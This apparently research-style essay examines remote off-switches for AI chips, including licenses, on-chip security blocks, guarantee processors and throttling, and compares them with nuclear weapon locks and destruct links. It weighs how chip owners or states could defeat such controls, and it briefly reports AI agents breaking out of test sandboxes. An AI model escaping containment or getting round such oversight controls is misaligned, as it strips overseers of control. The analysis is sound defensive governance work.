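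Frankel does not say how many commanders he asked, so this evidence is anecdotal. On engineering grounds, the commanders should have preferred the PAL, which needs no satellites and, according to Frankel, would have been much cheaper. They seem to have cared more about who had control at the moment of firing. A datacenter owner might also prefer command disablement, because a late approval would not idle the machines.

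A more troubling objection was that leaders might take risks with a missile they could call off. Frankel raised this himself when discussing launch on warning, the policy of firing missiles after sensors report an attack but before the enemy's warheads land. With a destruct link, a president could launch on a warning and then have about 20 more minutes to find out whether the attack was real. Frankel thought this would make the threat to launch more believable and so deter attacks better. But a president might also "play chicken" by launching missiles to frighten an opponent while planning to destroy them in flight.

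Frankel replied that 40 years of nuclear history hardly suggested such behavior. This is his weakest answer, because no leader in those years had a recallable missile, so the record can't show how a leader would use one. The opponent would also see real missiles coming and have to decide whether to fire back without knowing if anyone meant to stop them.

### Senator Nunn and the argument in 2024

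After the Cold War, the idea came back with the support of Sam Nunn, who had long been an influential senator on defense and now co-chaired the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a group that works to reduce nuclear dangers. In *Moving Away from Doomsday*, from March 2001, Nunn (2001) imagined a military briefer telling the new president that neither the United States nor Russia could divert or destroy its missiles after launch. By late May, Nunn was proposing self-destruct devices on the missiles of the United States, Russia and other countries, as Cole (2001) noted in *Strategic Weapons*.

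Senator Nunn presented destruct devices as an alternative to missile defense. Aviation Week's *CHEAP MISSILE DEFENSE* reports that he called them the shortest and cheapest route to it and pointed out that test missiles already had them. They could serve that purpose only for accidental and unauthorized launches, since no government would destroy a missile it had fired on purpose. RAND, a research organization, later included destruct-after-launch mechanisms among ten options it analyzed for making the U.S. and Russian arsenals safer. Neither Nunn's support nor the RAND study led the United States to install the devices on its armed missiles.

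In September 2024, von Hippel complained in *Arms Control Today* that the United States had many ways to ensure its land-based missiles would launch but "not a single system" to deal with a mistaken or unauthorized launch. Costlow (2024), in *A Challenge to Von Hippel's Essay on ICBMs*, called this plainly wrong. He wrote that each center that can launch a missile can also send an order to inhibit the launch, and that there are manual locks, safing pins and regular Air Force studies of how an unauthorized launch might happen. Von Hippel replied in *The Author Responds* (2024) that he had been writing about launches that were authorized but mistaken.

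Costlow was right that von Hippel's sentence was too sweeping, because it mentioned unauthorized launches. But every safeguard on Costlow's list works before the missile leaves the ground, and none would stop a president who gave a valid order because of a false alarm. Locks would not help, since the order would be genuine and the codes correct. Only a control that still worked after the order could stop the attack. Operating licenses for AI chips have a similar gap until they expire.

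Allen, a retired Marine general, and Levin, who runs a technology company, revived the proposal the same month. They argued that officials had "grossly underestimated" the country's ability to keep adversaries from attacking a missile's hardware and software, and that engineers can now secure a radio channel far better than before. They wanted the Minuteman replacement program to include a way to disarm warheads in flight. They are probably right that codes are harder to break than in Power's day. But a spy could still steal the code, and they assume that nobody has tampered with the missile's electronics.

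### The sixth test

Allen and Levin would accept a rocket that blew itself up, flew off into space or simply disarmed its warhead once the abort signal arrived. Frankel had agreed that silent disarming was surely the cheapest and simplest method, but concluded that it could not be the only one. A disarmed warhead keeps falling toward its target and looks the same on radar as a live one. The target country would have only the owner's word that it was harmless, and minutes to decide whether to retaliate.

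The destruction therefore had to be visible to the other country, which Frankel found surprisingly difficult to arrange. A conventional explosion would show up on radar, but a dishonest owner could stage one that left the warhead intact and on course. The only conclusive proof he found was a very small nuclear explosion high in space, whose X-rays the other country's satellites could detect. For cruise missiles, he proposed that the missile turn away from its target, climb to where radar could detect it more easily, and switch on a beacon.

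Frankel's problem adds a sixth test to the five that come from locks and custody rules:

6. The threatened party can confirm that disablement happened. The evidence must be hard for the owner to fake, the other side must be able to check it with instruments it trusts, and it must arrive before that side has to act.

A PAL never had to meet this test, because it was the weapon's owner who needed reassurance. A company shutting down its own runaway AI system wouldn't have to meet it either. The test applies when the danger is to someone else. If one government switched off a datacenter to satisfy another, the second government would need its own evidence that the chips had stopped.

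## How would AI chips be disabled from a distance?

The simplest way to stop a distant datacenter is still to tell its operator to cut the power, disconnect the network or suspend a customer's account. This works only if the operator is willing to comply or a government can force it to. A smuggler won't comply, and neither will a company whose own government has told it to keep running.

Willing operators are at least getting faster tools. In September 2026, Nvidia (2026) published a reference design, the Open Agent Safety Platform. Several AI labs had recently reported that agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, had broken out of their test environments. One half of the platform runs each agent in a sandbox, a closed-off part of the server's software. The other half, Sentry, runs on a network card with its own processor. In Nvidia's Vera Rubin systems, this card sits on the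 only path between the agent's server and the AI model, so an agent that took over the server would still have to get past the card to reach the model. Uko (2026) reports in *Nvidia launches Open Agent Safety Platform to restrain rogue AI agents* that the platform can quarantine an agent in milliseconds.

That is far quicker than sending someone to unplug a machine. But Sentry polices agents rather than chips, and it helps operators who want to control what runs on their machines. To stop an unwilling operator, a government would need a control that the operator can't remove.

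### Licenses that run out

Most designs for disabling AI chips remotely derive from two 2024 reports, the CNAS report on operating licenses and a RAND report by Gabriel Kulp and colleagues on a similar mechanism they called offline licensing.

In RAND's version, according to Ansari's summary, a GPU falls to 1% of its computing performance when its license expires, so a smuggler with 10,000 expired chips would have roughly the computing power of 100 working ones. Kulp and colleagues compared this to Intel On Demand, which lets customers pay to switch on features already present in their processors. The comparison shows that companies can sell hardware with locked functions, but it is weak evidence that RAND's lock would be secure, since few of Intel's customers would set up a laboratory to break a lock and avoid the fee.

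*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) would set the license's limit in floating-point operations, the additions and multiplications that make up AI computing. The chip would count its operations and shut down or slow severely when it reached the limit.

Nvidia's H100 already has counters for operations, memory accesses and power use, and RAND suggested adding logic to cap those counts at a limit set by the license. Ansari considers this the cheapest way to meter a chip but also the weakest against a hostile owner, because firmware can access the counters, which were designed for debugging. For now, Ansari would use them only for domestic regulation, where cloud companies cooperate.

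The size of the allowance determines how fast an authority can stop a chip by refusing to renew its license. A chip that performs 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second would perform about 6 × 10<sup>20</sup> in a week of continuous work. If the authority issued licenses of that size and then stopped, a chip with a fresh license could run for another week at full speed, or two weeks at half speed, because the allowance limits operations, not time.

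The allowance also applies to each chip rather than to the whole project. About 16,500 of these chips, each with a one-week license, could perform 10<sup>25</sup> operations, the amount of training above which the European Union's AI Act presumes a model poses systemic risk. A regulator who wanted to prevent one large training run would therefore have to consider how many licensed chips a developer has and how it connects them.

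Later proposals would use licenses for several purposes. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a small extra processor on each chip that would need a signed certificate at regular intervals. The issuing states would withhold the certificate from any diverted batch of chips. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* describes licensing as a "pause button" that governments or an international body could use to halt large-scale AI development after the chips were already in place.

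In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart describe a finer control called workload approval. A verifier would check each job against the rules and sign it, and the chips would run only signed jobs. They rate its feasibility as medium and expect development to take two to five years. To judge a job, however, the verifier may need to see much of a developer's algorithms, which developers guard closely. An ordinary operating license avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on what the chip is computing, but for the same reason it can't stop a dangerous job without stopping everything else on the chip.

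Designers also have to decide where on the chip to put the check. In 2024 Petrie proposed a firmware version that used security hardware already on the chips, because it would be the fastest to deploy. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* agrees that firmware would be quicker, but warns that an attacker with large resources might tamper with it. A firmware check can have a single point of failure, in which case defeating it in one place disables it for the whole chip.

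### Thousands of locks on one chip

Petrie's answer, in September 2025, was the security blocks, thousands of separate checks on every chip. Each block handles its own licenses, in six steps:

1. When the chip powers up, the allowance in every block is zero, so the logic that the blocks control doesn't work.

2. Each block generates a nonce, its one-time random number. A small controller on the chip collects the nonces and sends them out to the authorizer.

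3. The authorizer, which might be a national regulator or a group of countries, decides whether to approve the chip. If it does, it signs a license for each nonce.

4. The controller passes each license back to the block that generated the matching nonce. The block checks the signature and the nonce.

5. If the license is valid, the block adds a fixed amount to its allowance.

6. Every operation that the block permits reduces the allowance by one. When the allowance reaches zero, the block stops its part of the chip until another license arrives.

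The controller needs little protection because each block treats everything outside itself as untrusted. A corrupted controller could fail to deliver licenses, but it couldn't forge one.

A block is useful only if it controls a function the chip needs. Petrie's simplest example is a switch that sends a packet of data left if its address begins with 0 and right if it begins with 1. Other blocks could do addition. If some blocks stopped, misrouted data or wrong sums would ruin the overall computation. To use the chip without a license, an attacker would have to disable most of the blocks and leave the ordinary logic beside them undamaged.

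In computer security, the defender usually has to stop every attack because the attacker needs only one success. Petrie argues that the security blocks reverse this, because defeating one block gains an attacker almost nothing. That is true only if the blocks fail independently. A design mistake would be present in every copy of a block, so an attacker who found it could defeat them all in the same way. Petrie therefore suggests mixing several kinds of block on each chip, including some that use different cryptography and some that use none.

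The design also has a more modest goal than a nuclear lock. Petrie wants to prevent unauthorized use of 10,000 or more chips. If a laboratory spent months freeing a single chip, that chip would be nearly useless for training a large model. A nuclear lock has to keep a thief from opening even one weapon, despite months of trying.

Starting the allowance at zero strengthens the dead man's switch, which Petrie chose because an "off" message might never reach a stolen chip. A thief has to unplug a chip to carry it away, which erases its remaining allowance, so the chip is locked when it arrives even if no one has noticed the theft. The rule also affects honest datacenters, which have to obtain new licenses after a power cut before their chips can work again.

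The blocks would take up very little of the chip. Most of each block is the circuit that checks signatures, for which engineers have published a compact design of about 9,000 logic gates. At four transistors per gate that makes 36,000 transistors, which Petrie rounds up to 40,000 for the whole block. Nvidia's H100 has 80 billion transistors. With 10,000 blocks:

10,000 × 40,000 = 400 million transistors

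400 million ÷ 80 billion = 0.005, or 0.5%

This figure is a share of the chip's transistors, and it equals the share of the chip's area only if the blocks are packed as densely as everything else. Ansari also thinks 40,000 transistors per block may be too few once designers add protection against physical attacks. But even if every block had five times as many, the blocks would account for only 2.5% of the chip's transistors. Petrie's other concerns are more serious. The blocks could complicate the chip's physical layout, and a leading chip designer would have to agree to do the work.

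The authorizer would also have to sign a great many licenses. Petrie's estimate of license traffic assumes a million chips and two licenses per block per day. With 10,000 blocks on each chip, that comes to 20 billion signatures a day, or about 230,000 per second. Computers can sign at that rate, but the signing keys would be in constant use.

### A processor that watches the chip

A security block can check whether a chip's license is valid, but not what the chip is doing. In April 2025, Petrie and colleagues described a guarantee processor that could check both, in their papers on flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (flexHEG) for ARIA, a British government agency that funds research. All instructions and data going to or from the AI chip would pass through this processor, which could record, encrypt or block them.

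The processor could therefore enforce rules about particular kinds of work. One rule might cap the computation used to train any one model. Another might require regular tests during training and halt training if the model passed a set level of ability. A third might allow powerful models to run only on approved machines.

A cap on training has to work across thousands of chips, each of which does only a small part of the job. Petrie and colleagues propose a system of signed receipts. Whenever a chip produces an intermediate result, its guarantee processor attaches a receipt for the computation that went into it. The next chip's processor adds that chip's computation and passes the total along with the new result. If the next step would take the total over the limit, the processor blocks it. The accounting is complicated because results split and recombine many times during training, and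 the processors must not count the same work twice.

An authority could stop a chip with a guarantee processor by refusing to renew an operating license, as in the other designs. The flexHEG papers also contain a less obvious off-switch, which is the firmware update. The processor might have to install an update every three months or so to keep its security fixes and rules current, and it would block the chip if no update came. Whoever signs the updates could then stop every chip by not signing one. The authority could also shorten the interval, which would make the updates work much more like an operating license.

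Petrie and colleagues worry about giving anyone that much power, and suggest that a chip whose license runs out could fall back to a "baseline ruleset," which they compare to a bill of rights. The ruleset might always allow chips to run in small clusters, or to run any model that the authorities had signed as safe. If the authorities signed the most popular models, most chips serving the public could work without a license, and only developers would have to apply for one.

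This would make the switch less frightening to chip owners and much less useful in an emergency. If a signed model later turned out to be dangerous, the chips would keep running it even after every license had expired. No one could reliably fix a loophole in the baseline rules either, because owners would not need to install the fix. Petrie and colleagues acknowledge both problems. A government would have to decide in advance which computing it was willing never to stop, when it might know least about a model's dangers.

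Permanent destruction is a separate function in these designs. If the sealed enclosure around the chip detected a break-in, it could wipe the chip's secrets and, optionally, blow tiny fuses that would leave the chip useless. Petrie and colleagues keep this mechanism apart from the guarantee processor so that nobody can trigger it remotely. If the design works as intended, an enemy who gained control of the licensing system could idle the chips but not ruin them, which rules out the permanent form of the attack that General Power feared for missiles.

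Licenses might also help with the sixth test, which requires that a threatened party can confirm the shutdown. Petrie and colleagues suggest that a state could prove to others that nobody had issued a license for a particular device. The others would then know that the device was not running, even if they couldn't inspect it. But it is harder to prove that no license was issued than to prove that one was, and the proof would convince a rival only if the rival was already sure that the device couldn't run without a license.

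The guarantee processor can't detect the purpose of a computation, and better engineering would not change that. A search for software flaws looks the same whether the person running it means to repair the flaws or exploit them. The original idea, from the mathematician David "davidad" Dalrymple, was a chip that would enforce an agreed set of rules entirely by itself and never report to anyone. Petrie and colleagues concluded that this was probably infeasible, at least at first, partly because nobody can yet define "safe" precisely enough for a processor to check.

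A cruder first version could use a custom network card as the guarantee processor for a whole server, with locks, seals and cameras in place of a hardened enclosure. Petrie and Aarne (2025) consider this and other routes, including changes to firmware alone, in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*. Nvidia's Sentry similarly sits on a network card that traffic has to cross. But Sentry is designed to serve the operator, whereas a guarantee processor might have to resist tampering by the operator. Ansari also points out that nobody has published an estimate of how much sending all of a chip's traffic through another processor would slow the chip down.

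### Slowing a chip instead of stopping it

A complete shutdown is hard to order when the evidence is unclear, because other customers may have work on the same chips and the suspected AI system may turn out to be harmless. *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (Ma and Forzani, July 2026) proposes slowing the chip gradually instead. A slower AI system does less damage in an hour, which gives people more time to investigate.

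Ma and Forzani, with two colleagues at Princeton University, developed a method that restricts an AI chip's memory and leaves its arithmetic circuits alone. AI chips spend much of their time moving data, and they keep recently used data in a cache, a small, fast memory on the chip. Three of the four controls the researchers selected affect how much data the main cache holds, how long it takes to respond to a request, and how often it can respond. The fourth limits access to the smaller memory that each group of processing cores shares.

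An AI language model works in two phases, and the controls affect them very differently. In "prefill" the model reads the whole prompt at once, and in "decode" it writes the answer one piece at a time. The simulations produced these losses at the strongest setting:

| Control at its strongest setting | Performance lost in prefill | Performance lost in decode |
|---|---|---|
| Cache size cut to one-eighth | 80% | 3% |
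| Cache delay multiplied by eight | 3% | 80% |
| Cache response rate cut to one-eighth | 66% | 19% |
| Shared-memory access cut to one-eighth | 63% | 17% |

During prefill the chip reuses the same data many times, so a smaller cache forces it to keep fetching that data from slower memory. During decode it has little arithmetic to do while it waits, so every delay adds directly to the total time. An authority that wanted to slow both phases would have to combine controls. The combined loss is usually smaller than the sum of the separate losses because the controls' effects overlap, though a few pairs reinforce each other.

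The controls would add little circuitry and act quickly. Each needs at most about 10,000 extra flip-flops, circuits that store a single bit, and the shared-memory control needs none. Performance settles at its new level within 5,000 to 80,000 clock cycles. Ma and Forzani convert 80,000 cycles to about 50 milliseconds, but this seems to be an error. At the chip's speed of 1,410 million cycles per second, 80,000 cycles take about 57 microseconds.

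Ma and Forzani also tested six programs unrelated to language models, including scientific and graphics software. The memory controls generally slowed these programs far less than the AI work. The main exception was a simulation that also relies heavily on shared memory. Turning off some of the chip's cores instead slowed nearly all the work, AI and non-AI alike.

All of these figures come from a simulator set up to resemble Nvidia's A100, a chip from 2020. The simulator ran finished models, so the paper has no measurements for training. Ma and Forzani also leave open how anyone would decide to slow a chip. The trigger might be a signed order from an outside authority, or a detector on the chip that recognized dangerous behavior, which would depend on advances in understanding how AI models work.

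This is a form of command disablement because the order comes from outside. Ma and Forzani accept that an AI system or a hostile person may try to block the order, but they assume that nobody can alter the chip itself. Their design therefore suits a cooperative datacenter with a misbehaving AI system much better than a smuggler's warehouse. A designer could make the throttle permissive by having it take effect when a license expires, and RAND's fallback to 1% is already a crude version of that.

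How much the chips must be slowed depends on how many the other side has. A chip that loses 80% of its performance still has one-fifth, so the other side could make up the loss with five times as many chips. If each chip kept only 1%, it would need a hundred times as many. An AI system could also switch to a smaller model that runs acceptably on the slower chip. Ma and Forzani count that as success, because the smaller model would be less capable. Nuclear use control has no equivalent to this partial success, because a lock that let a thief set off a weapon at one-fifth of its yield would have failed.

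### How soon any of this could work

In April 2026 Ansari rated 20 mechanisms for governing AI through hardware on a four-step scale. "Currently deployable" means that working systems or functional prototypes exist. "Near-term" mechanisms need engineering but no basic research. Those that "require R&D" are technically plausible but lack working prototypes, and "speculative" ones have no clear path to being built. These are the ratings for mechanisms that could stop or limit chips, or help to do so:

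| Mechanism | Ansari's rating |
|---|---|
| Cloud company cuts off a customer | Currently deployable |
| Limits on cluster networking, imposed outside the chip | Near-term |
| Attestation using security features already on sale | Near-term |
| Counting operations on the chip | Requires R&D |
| Licenses enforced by hardware | Requires R&D |
| Off-switches built into the chip | Requires R&D |
| Remote slowing or disablement | Requires R&D; politically speculative |
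| Networking limits built into the chip | Speculative |
| Training runs that need several parties' signatures | Speculative |

Most of the mechanisms that work today are ones that a cooperative company or a national regulator can use, while those that would matter most under a treaty between rivals are the least developed. Ansari calls this a structural mismatch. It arises because a cloud company controls its machines and can therefore suspend an account with ordinary software, whereas a switch used to enforce a treaty has to keep working in a building that belongs to the other side.

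Ansari cites CNAS's estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to 4 years to fully develop on-chip mechanisms, and that the new chips would need about 4 more years to become widespread enough. If the companies started in January 2027, the mechanisms would be in wide use between mid-2032 and early 2035. Petrie and colleagues also expect that high physical security could take several years. They hope AI programming tools will make the verification software cheaper to maintain, but better software wouldn't replace the chips that people already own.

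If every new chip had a lock, the existing chips without one would fairly quickly become a small share of total computing power. Petrie cites an estimate that the computing power of all Nvidia chips doubles every 10 months. If that growth continued for four years, the total would double 4.8 times, to about 28 times its starting size, and the old chips would account for less than 4% of it.

The Nvidia chips made before the locks arrived would still exist, though, and would have the same total computing power as before, less that of any chips that had worn out. Developers also need less computing power each year to reach a given level of AI performance, so the old chips could train better models in 2035 than they could when they were new. Locks on new chips would not affect the old ones, which governments would have to find by other means.

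The opportunity to require locks may not last. Only a few companies can make the most advanced chips, with TSMC of Taiwan well ahead of the others, so a small group of governments could require a lock in nearly every new one. China is spending heavily to end its dependence on those companies. Ansari cites one assessment that Chinese self-sufficiency is years or decades away, and another that Chinese chips are catching up with recent Western designs. If the second is more accurate, China could have its own supply of unlocked chips before locked ones became common.

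The measures that companies and governments can take sooner are mostly checks. In *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, Avellar and Grunewald (2026) looked for measures that could be in place within about a year and sorted them by what each one verifies: where the chips are, who is using them, and whether the use is prohibited.

On November 30, 2026, Nvidia announced that it was expanding its export compliance programs. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports that "neoclouds" (newer companies that rent out AI chips) outside the United States will have to use Nvidia's free Fleet Intelligence software. The system covers more than 100,000 datacenter GPUs, according to *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (EconoTimes, 2026). It uses server data and communication delays to assess whether the chips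 are where they should be. A licensing authority would need the same information, because it can't single out diverted chips and stop renewing their licenses until it learns that they have moved.

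## Could someone holding the chips get past the mechanism?

An operating license is useful only if the chip's owner can't remove or disable the part that checks it. This is the second test from the nuclear record, that having the device should not be enough to bypass its controls. The designers of nuclear locks mostly had thieves in mind, but the attacker of an AI chip may be the customer who bought it, keeps it in his own building and employs engineers to study it.

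### Resisting an attack, showing it and reacting to it

Hardware can be tamper-resistant, tamper-evident or tamper-responsive, and one device can be all three. As *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* defines the terms, tamper-resistant hardware makes an attack too expensive for some attackers but not for all of them. Tamper-evident hardware lets an inspector see quickly and cheaply that an attack has happened, but doesn't prevent it. Tamper-responsive hardware responds to an attack it detects, for example by deleting its keys, much as active protection ruins a nuclear weapon. "Tamper-proof" means that no relevant attacker has the money and ability to succeed, so a case that is tamper-proof against a burglar may be only tamper-resistant against an intelligence agency.

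Petrie and Aarne hold that a tamper-evident enclosure is enough for checking how an owner has used the chips, provided that nobody could secretly open many enclosures. An enclosure meant to restrict the owner's future behavior must also disable the chip before an attacker can defeat the rules or extract the keys. A remote off-switch restricts future behavior, so evidence of tampering alone would not be enough to keep it working.

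### The boxes that guard bank PINs

Banks have bought tamper-responsive hardware for decades. Anderson's *Tamper Resistance* (2020), from the same textbook as his chapter on nuclear command, traces the idea to the 1970s. Banks wanted to keep customers' PINs secret, especially from their own staff, and decided ordinary computers were not secure enough. They adopted the hardware security module, a small computer in a strong metal case. It does the cryptographic work and keeps its keys in memory that erases itself when someone opens the case.

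The most difficult opponent was often the maintenance engineer, because he had a good reason to open the case and usually nobody with him understood the work. Makers eventually moved the batteries and other replaceable parts outside the protected core and sealed the core in a solid block. The best products also wrapped the core in a membrane that detects cutting or drilling.

The US government certifies these modules under a standard called FIPS 140, which has four levels. In outline, they require the following physical protection:

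| Level | Physical protection |
|---|---|
| 1 | Ordinary production-quality parts |
| 2 | Seals or coatings that show tampering |
| 3 | A strong case that erases the secrets when someone opens its covers |
| 4 | A complete envelope that detects an attack from any side and erases the secrets |

The gap between level 3 and level 4 is much larger than one level, because IBM's engineers had proposed six levels and the government adopted the first three, then made the sixth its level 4. Experts could often break into level 3 devices easily, and Anderson writes that a Swiss army knife is sometimes enough. He thinks many bankers who buy the modules don't know about the gap, because they mainly want a certificate that satisfies their auditors.

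Even a device with a level 4 certificate can be insecure. IBM's 4758 was the first commercial product to earn one, but the certificate covered only the hardware. Anderson and his students worked on the 4758 from 2000 to 2005 and never found a way through its physical defenses. They did find flaws in the banking software that most customers ran on it, and those flaws could make the device reveal PINs and keys. Likewise, a certificate for the enclosure around an AI chip would not show that the license check inside it was sound.

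In April 2025 Petrie and Aarne counted four level 4 devices on sale, made by IBM and a company called Private Machines. Nobody had publicly broken any of them, although it is unclear how well they would withstand an attack by a government. They are the best commercial evidence that tamper-responsive hardware can work. But unlike a bank that owns a security module, the owner of a locked AI chip may not want the hardware to stay secure.

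Satellite television is a closer comparison, because subscribers kept the decoder cards at home and many were willing to pay for a pirated one. Some cards shared a single secret key, so one successful attack let a pirate sell counterfeits in bulk. According to Anderson, attackers broke every smartcard on the market in the late 1990s. A decade later, breaking a good one could take a year and more than a million dollars, with no certainty of success. By 2020 he thought the attackers were catching up again. The television companies reduced their losses partly with better cards but largely by taking pirates to court. A regulator could also take smugglers to court, but that would not work against a government that had decided to defeat the mechanism on its own chips.

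The security features on today's AI chips are not a substitute for a new design. Ansari points out that researchers have repeatedly broken the trusted hardware in existing commercial processors. Tee and Happel (2026), in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, warn that someone with physical access might extract the keys used to identify current GPUs. They propose recognizing each GPU by measurable quirks of its hardware instead, and in small tests their method re-identified up to 100% of the chips. This would make it harder for an owner to pass one chip off as another, but would not prevent the owner from altering a chip.

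### Guarded weapons and unguarded chips

Other safeguards support the lock on a nuclear weapon. The weapon normally stays with the state that locked it, and *Nuclear Command and Control* describes armed forces guarding both the weapons and the devices that hold their codes, with frequent surprise inspections. Competing agencies try to break the designs during testing. A thief who got past the guards would have to defeat the lock while the owner's forces searched for him.

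American planners expected that a renegade government willing to steal a shipment of bombs would sacrifice some of them, and some of its technicians, to get one that worked. A datacenter owner could sacrifice many more devices, because he might have tens of thousands of identical chips. He could ruin several hundred while learning how the lock worked, even building a laboratory next door to study it, and then use what he had learned on the rest.

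However, even a lock that is eventually broken could still help, because AI chips go out of date, while a stolen nuclear weapon could stay dangerous for many years. Petrie and Aarne cite an estimate by Epoch AI, a research institute, that a generation of chips stops being useful for the most advanced AI development 2.7 to 3.9 years after its successor goes on sale. A lock that took four years to break could therefore keep a developer from competing at the frontier, though the unlocked chips would still be useful for many other purposes.

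Datacenters can have guards too. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), a proposed set of requirements for protecting the most valuable AI models, calls for secure buildings, shielded racks and entrances that stop one person from following another inside. It also calls for accelerators that protect a model even when someone physically attacks the hardware. Combining guards with tamper-resistant hardware resembles nuclear custody, and it makes sense when the owner fears thieves. But the guards work for the owner, so if the owner decided to break a treaty, they would keep inspectors out while the owner's engineers worked on the chips.

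### A billion dollars, or a government

Petrie's main opponent, the secret non-state project with $1 billion, would have to unlock at least 10,000 chips to defeat the purpose of the security blocks. It could therefore spend at most:

$1 billion ÷ 10,000 = $100,000 per chip

The real limit would be lower, because the project would also have to buy the chips, pay for research and run a datacenter. So the lock can be breakable, as long as unlocking each additional chip costs more than the project can afford or more than it would pay for an unlocked chip elsewhere.

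A state that openly tried to unlock its own chips would be harder to stop. It may already have the experts and laboratories, know of unpublished weaknesses in cryptography, and have helped design or manufacture the chips. Petrie does not claim that the blocks would certainly hold against such a state.

How openly an attacker can work matters almost as much as its budget. Petrie and Aarne compare a company that secretly evades domestic rules to Volkswagen, where dozens of employees helped cheat on emissions tests. They think a state secretly violating a treaty might use hundreds of specialists, but it would have to hide them from spies, whistleblowers and inspectors. A state that had openly abandoned the treaty might use thousands. It could set up a kind of production line for removing the locks, and evidence of tampering would no longer embarrass it.

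### Thousands of blocks and one mistake

Petrie argues that putting thousands of security blocks on each chip reverses the attacker's usual advantage, and the argument is strong for physical attacks on individual chips. An attacker facing 10,000 chips with 10,000 blocks each would have to disable more than half of the 100 million blocks.

Suppose an attacker succeeded with 99% of the blocks he tried, and a single failure ruined the chip. His chance of defeating 5,000 blocks on one chip would be 0.99<sup>5,000</sup>, or less than one in a billion trillion. But this calculation assumes that the blocks fail independently. If there were a 5% chance that all the blocks had the same exploitable flaw, his chance of defeating the whole chip would be at least 5%, and adding more blocks would not reduce it.

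The US Air Force made a similar mistake with human checks. In 2007 an aircraft flew from North Dakota to Louisiana with six nuclear-armed cruise missiles that its crew believed were carrying dummy warheads. *Nuclear Command and Control* lists five checks that should have caught the error. If the checks were independent and each missed one error in ten, all five would fail together only once in 100,000 times. All five did fail, and the warheads were missing for 36 hours. The airmen had replaced the official procedure with an informal checklist, and people skipped their own checks because they relied on everyone else's.

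The security blocks could all fail together even without a shared design flaw. Someone who stole the private key that signs the licenses could unlock the chips without tampering with any of the blocks. Someone at the design company or the factory could also secretly alter the circuits before the chips were made.

Ansari considers a state compromising the factory a more serious threat than a state attacking finished chips. Editing thousands of chips one at a time is economically implausible even for a government, but a hidden change at the factory would affect an entire production run. The risk is greater under a treaty, because each state would want its own engineers involved in the design before it trusted the result. Petrie and Aarne warn that a state could use this involvement to introduce subtle weaknesses, which would be very difficult to rule out.

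### Different blocks, and a sample of the chips

Petrie suggests defending against shared flaws by mixing different kinds of blocks. Some would check signatures with different mathematical methods, including ones meant to withstand future quantum computers. Others would replace the random nonce with a counter, in case the random number generator was faulty, and others would share a secret key with the authority instead of using public-key cryptography. If each kind controlled something essential, an attacker would have to defeat all of them.

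One drawback of this variety is that the blocks with shared keys store secrets on the chip, which the main design does not, and the authority has to keep a matching record for every chip. Another proposed block uses no cryptography, only a long list of secret bits, and each license reveals some of them. Petrie estimates that after five years of monthly licenses, an attacker who had saved them all could forge a new one by guessing for about a year. This block is much weaker than a signature, but it would still work if someone broke the cryptography in the other blocks.

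Someone who stole the signing key could unlock every kind of block that relied on it. Petrie therefore suggests using different keys for different batches of chips, so that one theft would not unlock them all. This would be hard because the main design builds the public key permanently into the circuit. The factory would have to change part of its production pattern for each batch, and nobody could replace a compromised key on chips already sold.

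To detect a compromised factory, Petrie proposes auditing the final design, then taking apart a random sample of finished chips and comparing images of their circuits with it. If a fraction *f* of the chips are altered, the chance that a sample of *n* chips includes at least one is:

1 − (1 − *f*)<sup>*n*</sup>

If a factory altered 10,000 chips out of a million, *f* would be 0.01. A sample of 300 would include at least one altered chip about 95% of the time. If the factory altered every chip, a sample of one would be enough.

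An inspector would still have to recognize the alteration among tens of billions of transistors. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* notes that larger and more complex chips make it harder for an attacker to find the security features and for a defender to find hidden changes. Sampling is therefore better at catching a factory that carelessly alters a few chips than one that makes a tiny, well-hidden change to all of them.

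Nuclear diplomacy offers a precedent for sampling. Scientists designed sealed seismic sensors that one country would place on another's test sites to detect forbidden nuclear tests. Whichever side built the sensors, the other would suspect hidden functions. *Nuclear Command and Control* describes one proposed solution, in which the builder would produce several sensors and let the other side choose some to dismantle. The sensors would create their secret keys only after both sides had sealed the devices. The same procedure could work for chips, but chips are much harder to inspect than seismic sensors.

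Guarantee processors, the separate processors that would enforce rules on an AI chip, could also be varied. Petrie and Aarne suggest buying three from different manufacturers, running the same instructions on all of them and following the majority. An attacker would then have to compromise two factories. Using three manufacturers would be impractical for the AI chip itself because so few companies can make one, but a guarantee processor can be smaller, simpler and slower.

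### Sealing a hot chip

The flexHEG papers propose a sealed enclosure with sensors in its walls to detect a break-in and other sensors to detect abnormal temperatures, voltages, light or radiation. A battery would keep the sensors working when the chip was unplugged.

Existing tamper protection mostly comes from low-power devices such as smartcards, and AI chips give off much more heat. Nvidia's B200 gives off up to 1,200 watts, as much as a small electric heater. The treaty sensors could sit in a steel tube under concrete, but an AI chip would quickly overheat there. Its enclosure has to let heat out either through a very thin barrier between the chip and its cooler or through openings for air or liquid. Petrie and Aarne suggest filling the openings with metal foam that leaves no straight path inside, but any opening makes the enclosure harder to secure.

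Data also has to cross the enclosure's walls, and an H100 can exchange 900 gigabytes per second with neighboring chips. If each chip has its own enclosure, that traffic has to be encrypted so that nobody can read or alter it between enclosures. Petrie and Aarne estimate that the encryption would take about 3% as much computing as the chip itself can do. Putting a whole rack in one enclosure would keep most of the traffic inside.

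A large enclosure is harder to maintain, though. When Meta trained Llama 3 on 16,000 H100s, the work stopped 466 times in 54 days, about once every three hours. Hardware problems caused most of the unexpected stops. Technicians can't replace a faulty part in an enclosure that destroys its contents when opened. The builder could include spare chips and leave the broken ones in place, at extra cost. A larger enclosure is also a more valuable target, because an attacker who gets inside frees everything in it at once.

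Another option is to derive a key from the enclosure's wall. The chip would measure electrical properties of the wall, which differ slightly between enclosures, and compute the key from them. Cutting the wall would change the measurements and destroy the key, even if the battery was dead. But losing the key stops the chip only if the key protects something the chip needs, such as its firmware. Every chip of that type might use the same firmware, so a single leaked copy could defeat this protection on all of them.

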